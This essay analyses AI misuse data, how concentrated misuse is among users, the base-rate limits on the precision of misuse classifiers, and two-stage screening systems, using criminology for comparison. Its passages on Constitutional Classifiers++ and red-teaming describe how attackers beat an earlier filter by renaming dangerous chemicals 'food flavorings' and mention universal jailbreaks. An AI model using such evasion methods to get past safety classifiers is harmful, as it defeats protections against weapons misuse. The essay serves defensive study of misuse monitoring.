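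OpenAI has published similar case studies since February 2024. By October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it had disrupted more than 40 networks. Many of the networks' requests were for translation, debugging or help with a website, and looked harmful only in context. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the attackers new capabilities. Anthropic's account of AI agents running whole attacks is more alarming, but much of it dates from 2026, when models were more capable.

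Organised fraud from Cambodia appears repeatedly in reports of AI misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam with separate teams for finding victims, flirting with them and supervising the work. Daily reports listed how much money the scammers hoped to extract from each victim. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported another round of bans, covering accounts in the Cambodian town of Poipet that were involved in romance, investment and fake-police scams. These may be different gangs, but fraud from the country has clearly continued despite individual bans.

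ChatGPT often plays a small part in a large operation. OpenAI's February report describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. This looked like a civil servant's routine editing, but the status reports described a campaign to silence critics of the government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. ChatGPT had refused to help plan one of the campaign's operations, which targeted Japan's prime minister, and the group apparently went ahead without it.

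Elaborate operations can also achieve very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert institute with misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The operation seems to have reached relatively small audiences. In another campaign, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference came mostly from how popular the posting accounts were, and a provider can't see that from the request.

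It can also be hard to tell who counts as an actor. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing who was behind the centre.

### What ban data leave out

Counts of banned accounts don't show how common misuse is, because measuring that would also require the total number of users and an estimate of how much misuse goes undetected. The 832 accounts are also a tiny fraction of the 1.45 million that Anthropic banned for various reasons in half a year.

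Records of AI misuse, like crime records, probably miss the most careful actors. They probably also miss people who ask only a few questions. Even when Anthropic bans such a person, the account may contain too little detail for a study like the one by Guru and colleagues. Their data are therefore weakest on dangerous users who leave little trace, whom providers have most reason to fear. Providers can also miss busy operations. A tip from outside investigators alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to produce daily radio content.

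Another problem with case studies is that companies choose the notable ones, so the space a report gives a topic doesn't show how common it is. Anthropic's September report has about 40 pages on influence operations and four on scams, but this is not good evidence that propagandists outnumber fraudsters ten to one.

Ban data also exclude everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that users had downloaded deepfake versions of two popular image models about 1.5 million times from one website, Civitai. One person can download many versions, so the number of people involved is unknown.

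One actor can also control thousands of accounts. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to one coordinated distillation campaign. Anthropic attributes another campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

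Many actors can also share one account. The scientist with the poxvirus grant, for example, shared one with more than a dozen unrelated customers of the same reseller. When criminals use stolen access keys, their activity appears under the victim's name. A provider that treats each account as a person will therefore count some actors as thousands of people and some groups of actors as one person, and these errors won't necessarily cancel out.

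### How misuse is spread over users

The best evidence on frequency concentration comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study of images made by Grok, a chatbot that people can call on in public posts on X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million conversations from February and March 2026 and were able to analyse about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged conversations in which users had probably asked for and received sexualised images of real people, and a human annotator checked each one. The annotator confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3% of the image conversations analysed. Most were probably non-consensual, although in 57 the users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

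The cases came from 839 users:

| Users | Share of the 839 users | Approximate number of cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine most active | 1% | 310 | 20% |
| The other 161 with more than one case | 19% | 547 | 36% |
| The 669 with one case | 80% | 669 | 44% |

The top fifth of these users were responsible for 56% of the cases. Martinez and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary crime, where the top fifth of offenders commit 58% of crimes.

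Chance can't explain the pattern. The 839 people were 4.2% of everyone in the data who asked Grok for an image, which implies a total of about 20,000. If all of them had been equally likely to make such a request, about 55 would have had two or more cases, but 170 did. It would also have been practically impossible for nine people to average 34 cases each.

However, heavy use of Grok in general might explain part of this skew. Someone who asks for a hundred images has more opportunities to ask for an abusive one than someone who asks for two, and ordinary AI use can be extremely uneven. *WildChat* (2024) is a public log of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that 2% of the users who wrote fiction there had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's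 share of the log from 34% to 7%. A provider that finds a similar skew in misuse should check whether those users do more of everything.

WildChat is less useful for measuring misuse. An automated filter marked some messages as toxic, but 88.5% of those from users were sexual, and a sexual story does not necessarily harm anyone. The log also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which can change when they go to a café and can be the same for a whole household. For this reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) recommends caution with any findings about individual WildChat users.

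Fontana and colleagues' Grok figures come from only a sample of public posts, so some people with one case had probably made other requests that the sample missed. This would make misuse look less concentrated than it was, but bursts of edits to one photograph could make it look more concentrated.

In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and tried to block edits that put real people in revealing clothes, so users who still managed to make such edits in February may have been unusually persistent. Before the restrictions, Grok had produced millions of sexualised images within weeks, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate cited by Fontana and colleagues. When misuse was that easy, it may well have been spread over many more casual users.

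Casual users still mattered a great deal in the later period. Banning everyone at their first confirmed case would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), even if nobody had come back under another name. The other 839 were first cases, which could only have been stopped by a safeguard that works on users with no previous confirmed case.

There is therefore good evidence that a few actors commit most of the misuse, but only for one kind of misuse on one platform. The companies have not published the counts per actor needed to tell whether the same is true of hacking, fraud and influence operations. The distillation campaigns suggest that a few organisations can make most of the requests, but distillation needs far more requests than most other misuse.

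Harm from cyberattacks seems likely to be concentrated in a few severe cases, since a single breach can expose the data of thousands of organisations. Such concentration seems even likelier for biology, but nobody has measured it in either field. The risk scores are unsuitable for measuring it, and OpenAI had to judge the damage done by the Cambodian scammers mainly from what they typed into ChatGPT, which it could not verify. Measuring it properly would mean linking banned actors to money lost, systems breached or people hurt. Victims, banks and the police hold most of that information.

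## What rare misuse does to false positives

A provider has to notice a user before it can investigate, ban or report them, and it usually does so with an automated detector. When misuse is rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

Developers usually describe a detector by its recall and its false positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags, where an exchange is one request and the model's answer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. But a provider deciding what to do about a flagged exchange needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful.

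### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the four numbers. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share b × r of all exchanges is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless but flagged anyway. So:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges, of which one in a million is harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 of the 99,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90 / 50,090, or 0.18%, which means that about one flag in 557 is correct.

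The flag is still informative, because it is 1,800 times more likely to appear on a harmful exchange than on a harmless one. It raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 557, which is low only because the starting probability was so low.

Raising recall so that the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges would increase precision only to 0.20%, whereas halving the false positive rate would double precision from 0.18% to 0.36%. For half of the flags to be right, b × r must equal (1 − b) × f, where b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The false positive rate would therefore have to fall to about one in a million, more than 500 times lower than the 0.05% in the example.

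The base rate matters just as much. This is the same classifier on the same 100 million exchanges:

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | about 50,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | about 50,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | about 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9 | about 50,000 | 0.02% |

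The same classifier can therefore be mostly right when it flags a common kind of misuse and almost always wrong when it flags a rare one. A provider can also raise precision by separating users into groups with different base rates of misuse, which is one argument for trusted access.

Test sets for detectors usually contain a much higher share of misuse than real traffic does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) includes a set of 1,165 conversations, 582 of them harmful, to test whether monitors detect a harmful task split into innocent-looking steps. The classifier from the example would have a precision of 99.9% on a set like that. The paper therefore avoids measures that change with the share of harmful cases and reports recall at a fixed false positive rate.

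*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict unethical actions by AI models, adjusts precision for the base rate, but it assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its warnings are correct. A monitor that barely met both thresholds would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If one case in a million were bad, about one in 37,000 of that monitor's warnings would be correct.

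### Earlier versions of the problem

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) examined the tests clinicians used to classify patients and predict their outcomes. They argued that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would, and complained that researchers almost never reported the base rates needed to check this. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had noticed colleagues confusing the probability of a test sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. Readers make the same mistake if they conclude that 90% of the people a classifier flags are attackers because it catches 90% of attacks.

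The classifier in the example fails Meehl and Rosen's test badly. A provider that assumed every exchange was harmless would be wrong 100 times in 100 million, while the classifier is wrong about 50,010 times. The classifier can still be useful, because this comparison treats a delayed student and a missed poisoner as equally serious errors. But the case for using it depends on how much worse it is to miss a poisoner than to delay a student.

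Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log entries a day. Two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share drops to 58%. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson wrote that people would then ignore them.

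Axelsson was concerned about the person who has to respond to an alarm. No experiments had been done on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. A reviewer at an AI company who has read 500 harmless conversations in a row may well skim the harmful one that follows.

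He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log entries without a matching rise in intrusions. The same could happen with AI services. If ordinary use grows faster than misuse, precision falls even though the classifier is as good as before.

### From exchanges to people

The calculation so far covers single exchanges, but providers ban people, and a daily user gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If the false positive rate is f and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n harmless exchanges is 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, a user with 500 harmless exchanges has a 22% chance of at least one false positive.

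*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this formula to warn developers who test a monitor on single steps and then use it on whole tasks. A 5% false alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps. If the steps are not independent, the rate for the whole task can be anywhere from the rate for one step to that rate multiplied by the number of steps. For the user with 500 exchanges, that range is 0.05% to 25%.

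Errors are not independent in practice, because some people's ordinary work looks like misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested detectors for cyberattack requests. One detector, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The much smaller detector they selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

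Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, found a similar gap with a detector built at the AI company Reflection AI. At one setting, it flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity requests. The real gap is probably wider, because a coding session can run to a million tokens and has many more chances to trigger a false alarm than a single request.

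One remedy is to act only when a user has collected several flags, say three. Whether this works depends on how the errors are spread among users. Suppose the 100 million exchanges come from 200,000 harmless users with 500 exchanges each, plus ten misusers who each make ten harmful requests. If errors are independent, the three-flag rule works fairly well.

Suppose 4,000 of the harmless users are biologists and security workers with a false positive rate of 1%, while the rate for the rest is about 0.03%. The average is still 0.05%, and the gap between the two groups is within the range Kramár and colleagues found.

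| Rule | Harmless users caught if errors are independent | Harmless users caught if errors cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 44,000 | 32,000 |
| At least three flags | 430 | 3,600 |

The three-flag rule catches all ten misusers whether its errors are independent or clustered. With independent errors, one in 44 of the people it catches is a misuser. With clustered errors, the figure is about one in 360, and 97% of the harmless people caught are biologists or security workers. A virologist's third flag adds little evidence of misuse because it has the same cause as the first two.

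The rule also misses anyone who asks a single dangerous question, or who spreads ten across ten accounts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* compared such "m-strike" rules with policies that calculate how long to wait before acting on an alarm. In simulations, a simple version of the waiting policy did better. Waiting gives a provider time to gather other evidence, but it works poorly when a single exchange could cause the harm.

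### When a weak signal is enough

A precision of 0.18% sounds too low to act on, but that depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful. If the provider acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), where C(false alarm) is the cost of acting against a harmless user. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the harm that acting would have prevented. Acting is better when:

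p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

This threshold is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out how to make the best decisions when some errors are worse than others. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. At a precision of 0.18%, acting makes sense only if a miss is more than about 556 times as bad as a false alarm.

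Falling back to a less capable model can meet that condition. If each harmless user who gets the weaker answer loses five minutes, harmless users lose about 46 hours in total for every harmful exchange the provider interrupts. That loss is worth accepting if the exchange would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if it would have produced one more spam email. Anthropic made a more extreme version of this tradeoff when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

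A ban at the same precision would close the accounts of about 556 harmless people for each misuser. Some would lose a tool their job depends on. Reporting flagged users to the police would be worse, since about 556 innocent people might face an investigation for each misuser, and the police would soon stop reading the reports.

One could object that the formula justifies any ban if the possible harm is large enough. If failing to ban a would-be mass murderer is a million times worse than a wrongful ban, the threshold is about one in a million, and a precision of 0.18% is far above it.

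But the formula compares acting with doing nothing, and the provider has other choices. If fallback has already kept the dangerous answer from the user, a ban can prevent only the harm from later requests. The provider can also have someone read the exchange before deciding whether to ban the user. At ten minutes each, reading 557 flagged exchanges takes about 93 hours, which is worth doing to avoid 556 wrongful bans. So even if the harm would be catastrophic, a single flag is a reason to look more closely before banning anyone.

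Doctors face the same choice when a patient might be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds instead of one. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without further tests above the upper one. A provider could similarly use fallback at a very low probability of harm, human review at a somewhat higher one, and bans only when review has shown that misuse is likely. The thresholds for review also depend on how many reviewers the provider has and how reliable they are.

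When developers choose the score at which a classifier flags an exchange, they judge how bad false alarms are compared with missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues made this judgement explicit. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless security questions, where they considered occasional errors acceptable. Because these weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss still counts for far more than a single false alarm. If one exchange in a million were harmful, one miss would count as much as 100,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

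They had first tried a weight of 1 for misses. For the type of detector they selected, the change made a large difference:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

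Stricter settings catch more attacks, but the extra false alarms affect security workers far more than other programmers. The stricter settings add about five false alarms per 1,000 ordinary coding prompts and 47 per 1,000 harmless security questions.

### Screening in two stages

A classifier that produces fewer false positives and false negatives is usually a bigger model, and running a big model on every exchange is expensive. If the classifier is as large as the model it monitors, it can double the cost of the service. Two-stage screening reduces this cost by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and an expensive one only on the exchanges that the cheap one flags.

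Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons works this way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version that they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A probe checks every exchange. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It updates its score with every token and averages over neighbouring tokens, which keeps one odd word from setting it off.

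2. If the score passes a loose threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. This classifier reads the request and the answer together. Attackers had beaten an earlier system by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer.

3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

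Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The second classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of the traffic it received.

The next table applies these two rates to the invented case. The recall figures are also invented. The probe sends 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges to the second stage, which recognises 90 of those 98.

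| | Harmless exchanges | Harmful exchanges | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | about 100 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Sent to the second classifier | about 5.5 million | 98 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Refused | about 50,000 | 90 | 1 in 557 |

Refusing everything the probe flags would have meant 5.5 million false alarms. Because a flag leads only to a second check, the probe's threshold can be loose. It also needs to be loose, because the second classifier checks only what the probe flags and can't catch harmful exchanges the probe misses.

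A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both classifiers flagged every mention of a virus, the second would repeat the first one's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining a probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. However, the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often.

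The system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. Running the second classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would by itself reduce computation about eighteenfold, and much of the remaining saving comes from using a more efficient second classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% more computation if it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with about 24% for the first version of the classifiers.

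Google's experiments also supported using two stages. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error rates were highly uncertain.

Two-stage screening has reduced false positives less than Anthropic's headline figure, an 87% fall in refusals, implies. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original classifiers' 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a more recent system of the older design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic, and compared with that the fall is about a third. An intermediate version of the two-stage system refused even less, at 0.036%, but it cost eight times as much to run and testers found more ways around it. The final system's main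 gains are lower running costs and better resistance to attack.

To measure that resistance, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the system, which is known as red-teaming. They spent more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. This is a strong result, but the testers may not have been the most dangerous attackers. The paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak in the intermediate system, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

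### What a refusal rate can show

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues counted all refused queries, including any harmful ones. When misuse is rare, the two rates are nearly equal. A classifier flags b × r + (1 − b) × f of all exchanges, and when b is tiny, this share is very close to f, the false positive rate. In the invented case, the flag rate is 0.05009% and the false positive rate is 0.05%. A provider can therefore estimate its false positive rate from its flag rate, without deciding which flags were right.

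The shortcut fails when misuse is common. In the sample of Grok's image conversations from early 2026, about 3% contained a confirmed sexualised image of a real person. If a filter had flagged 3% of those conversations, anywhere from none to all of its flags could have been false alarms.

The shortcut is very useful where it works, because measuring a low false positive rate takes a very large number of harmless cases. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no higher than 5%. By the same formula, a rate of one in a million needs about three million cases. Alfano and colleagues tested one classifier on 3,217 harmless coding sessions and got no false alarms, but even that result could not rule out a rate of about 0.1%. A large provider handles enough traffic to measure much lower rates.

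Live traffic also avoids a second problem with laboratory tests, where the error rate can change when the tasks do. Gao set thresholds for monitors that check AI agents for signs of hijacking, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of cases. On new tasks, the main monitors that used the model's internal activity had false alarm rates of 19% and 20%. But a refusal rate from live traffic is an average, so virologists could be refused much more often than the overall 0.05%.

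Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the classifier missed. In the invented case, lowering recall from 90% to 10% would reduce the flag rate from 0.05009% to 0.05001%, which no one would notice. Checking the exchanges the classifier let through would hardly help either. If reviewers read a million of them at random and recognised every harmful one, their chance of finding none would be about 90% with a recall of 90%, and about 40% with a recall of 10%.

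Developers therefore measure recall on attacks they have collected or invented, and the result depends heavily on which attacks they use. The detector Alfano and colleagues built caught 93% of harmful passages in their own test set, but 79% of harmful requests in an outside benchmark at the same setting. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of plain attack requests and 42% of those that another AI model had rewritten as stories.

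Real attackers can also adapt. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks recorded against their company's model and found that adding the detector would have cut the attack success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacking program had never faced the detector, so it could not have learned to avoid it. Even so, at least one successful attack went undetected for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety because a real adversary can always try something the benchmark's designers did not think of. The attackers a provider most needs to catch are likely to be the ones who try hardest, so its recall on them could be far below any figure it has measured.

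## Finding and removing the most harmful users

A classifier that misses most of an attacker's requests may still expose the attacker. If it catches one harmful request in ten, and its misses are independent, someone who makes twenty such requests has an 88% chance of being flagged at least once. An investigator can start from that flag and look for the user's other harmful requests. This is the main attraction of targeted measures, and it depends on the attacker making repeated requests.

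### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement against an account usually starts with an automated signal, followed by human investigation, linking of related accounts, and then a ban. In a few cases the provider also tells other companies or the police. Later steps need stronger evidence because mistakes there do more damage.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists sources of automated signals, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Users and outsiders can also report problems. Weak evidence is enough for a flag that leads only to a closer look.

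A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers also consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. They need enough evidence to tell a crime novelist from someone planning a crime, and the conversation may not contain it. In a hacking case, they may be able to check facts outside the chat, such as whether the network belongs to the user's employer.

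If the reviewer finds serious misuse, the next step is to find the same actor's other accounts. Linking an account to the actor by mistake gets a stranger banned. A link is stronger when fewer unrelated people share the feature it is based on. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably belong to one person or household, but two accounts on the same university network could belong to any of 30,000 students. An investigator can combine several weak links, such as the same device, the same working hours and the same unusual text pasted into both accounts.

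A ban requires a breach of the company's rules, which is much easier to establish than a crime. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from a country it does not serve, and other breaches of its terms. The company does not have to prove what the user intended. It can also reverse a ban, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence than a court would.

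Sharing information with other companies needs more care. Nimmo (2025) writes that OpenAI shares insights with partners where appropriate. Sharing some information, such as the address of a server that controls malware, poses little risk to innocent people. Sharing someone's email address is riskier, because one company's mistake could then shut that person out of several services. Technology companies already exchange such details about suspected child abusers through a programme called Lantern. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* links to Lantern in arguing for coordination. A company that receives a shared signal should treat it as a lead and check it against its own evidence.

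The last step is referral to the police. OpenAI investigates the most worrying cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This requires predicting what somebody will do, which is far harder to get right than reporting what they have already done.

Companies can find known child abuse material by matching files against a database, which they can't do with threats of violence. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic sent 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash-matching. In those cases the file itself is the evidence, and US law requires companies to report it.

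### How often bans are wrong

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
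| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It does not explain either increase. Reversals rose faster than bans, which could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it became more willing to admit them.

The share of all bans that were wrong is unknown. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans, and the true share is probably higher because most banned users never appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. That estimate is probably far too high, since an innocent user has more reason to appeal than someone with a hundred throwaway accounts.

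These totals also suggest that people investigate only a small share of cases in depth. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. At ten minutes per account, checking them all would take about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours every day, so most of the bans are presumably automatic.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has figures for child safety reports and government requests for data, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also makes mistakes. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug. A reply confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

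### Selective incapacitation

Criminologists have long argued about whether the worst offenders can be identified in advance. "Incapacitation" means preventing crime by making someone unable to commit it, usually by locking them up. Banning a user is a mild form of this. In *Selective Incapacitation* (1982), Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse of the RAND Corporation proposed longer sentences for robbers and burglars who were likely to offend most, and shorter ones for the rest.

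They used a survey of about 2,200 inmates in California, Michigan and Texas, who reported how many crimes they had committed before their arrest. Half of the active robbers reported about five robberies a year or fewer, while the most active tenth reported more than 80. Greenwood and Abrahamse gave inmates a point for each of seven facts:

- an earlier conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the previous two years spent locked up
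- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state juvenile institution
- drug use in the previous two years
- drug use as a juvenile
- less than half of the previous two years spent in work.

Inmates with four or more points counted as high-rate offenders. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that sentencing on this basis could reduce robbery in California by as much as 20% without putting more robbers in prison.

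However, roughly half of the inmates with high scores had not been high-rate offenders, even by their own account. Under the proposal, they would have served extra years to prevent crimes they were not going to commit.

The points and the crime rates came from the same interviews about the inmates' pasts, so the scores were not really predictions either. Courts would also have had worse information than the researchers. Inmates had little to lose by telling researchers about their teenage drug use, but a defendant facing a longer sentence would keep quiet about it.

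Christy Visher's re-analysis of the survey for a National Academy of Sciences panel, *The RAND Inmate Survey* (1986), found that the estimated crime rates depended heavily on how researchers interpreted vague answers from a few extremely active inmates. Many robbers also give up robbery within a few years, so a long sentence partly covers years after they would have stopped anyway. After such corrections, the likely reduction in robbery was more like 5 to 10%.

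Greenwood and Susan Turner then tested the idea in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited* (1987). They followed the California inmates after their release and found that the scale predicted poorly who would have the most arrests.

Offenders can stand out in hindsight even if nothing distinguished them beforehand. Alfred Blumstein and Soumyo Moitra showed this in 1980 using the Philadelphia cohort. After a boy's third arrest, his chance of another was about 72%, and it stayed near that level after each further arrest.

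Suppose 1,000 boys have three arrests each, and after each arrest every boy has a 72% chance of being arrested again. About 720 will reach a fourth arrest, 518 a fifth and 100 a tenth. Those 100 boys will account for 37% of all arrests after the third. At the third arrest they had the same prospects as the other 900, so no test could have picked them out at that point, even though their later records make them look like a special class of criminal.

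The Philadelphia boys as a whole clearly differed in how dangerous they were, and having three arrests was itself informative. But past a certain point, a longer record may add little information about who will keep offending longest. AI providers have a similar difficulty. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, the number of hacking techniques an account had used was only weakly related to its risk.

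Unlike courts, providers can watch the misuse itself instead of guessing from someone's work history, and a mistaken ban does much less harm than a mistaken prison sentence. Providers can therefore act on weaker predictions, but they should expect to remove much less harm than was calculated in hindsight.

### Targeting that worked

Police have had better results when they chose people based on their current behavior and warned them of the consequences of continuing. Criminologists call this focused deterrence. The best-known example is Operation Ceasefire, which began in Boston in the mid-1990s. About 1,300 gang members, less than 1% of the city's young people, were responsible for at least 60% of its youth homicides. Officials met with the gangs and warned that if any member killed someone, police and prosecutors would use every legal means against the whole gang. Social workers and clergy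 offered help to members who wanted to leave.

*Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence* (Braga, Kennedy and colleagues, 2001) estimated that Ceasefire was associated with a 63% fall in monthly youth homicides. Homicide was falling in many American cities at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall Ceasefire caused. *Deterring Gang-Involved Gun Violence* (Braga, Hureau and Papachristos, 2014) compared gangs that had received the warnings with similar gangs that had not. Shootings by the warned gangs fell by 31% relative to the others, which is still a large effect but about half the size of the 2001 estimate.

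The wider evidence has the same pattern. *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2018) combined 24 evaluations and found an average reduction in crime of 0.38 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. The effect was about 0.66 for programmes aimed at gangs and only 0.09 for those aimed at drug markets. None of the evaluations was randomised. Those with closely matched comparison groups found an effect of about 0.2, while those with weaker comparison groups found about 0.7, so the average is probably too high.

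A randomised trial in Philadelphia provides some evidence for a related approach. Police identified repeat offenders in violent areas and gave them frequent attention, from conversations to arrests. *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* (Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2015) found 42% less violent crime in these areas than in control areas. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 treated areas and seven controls.

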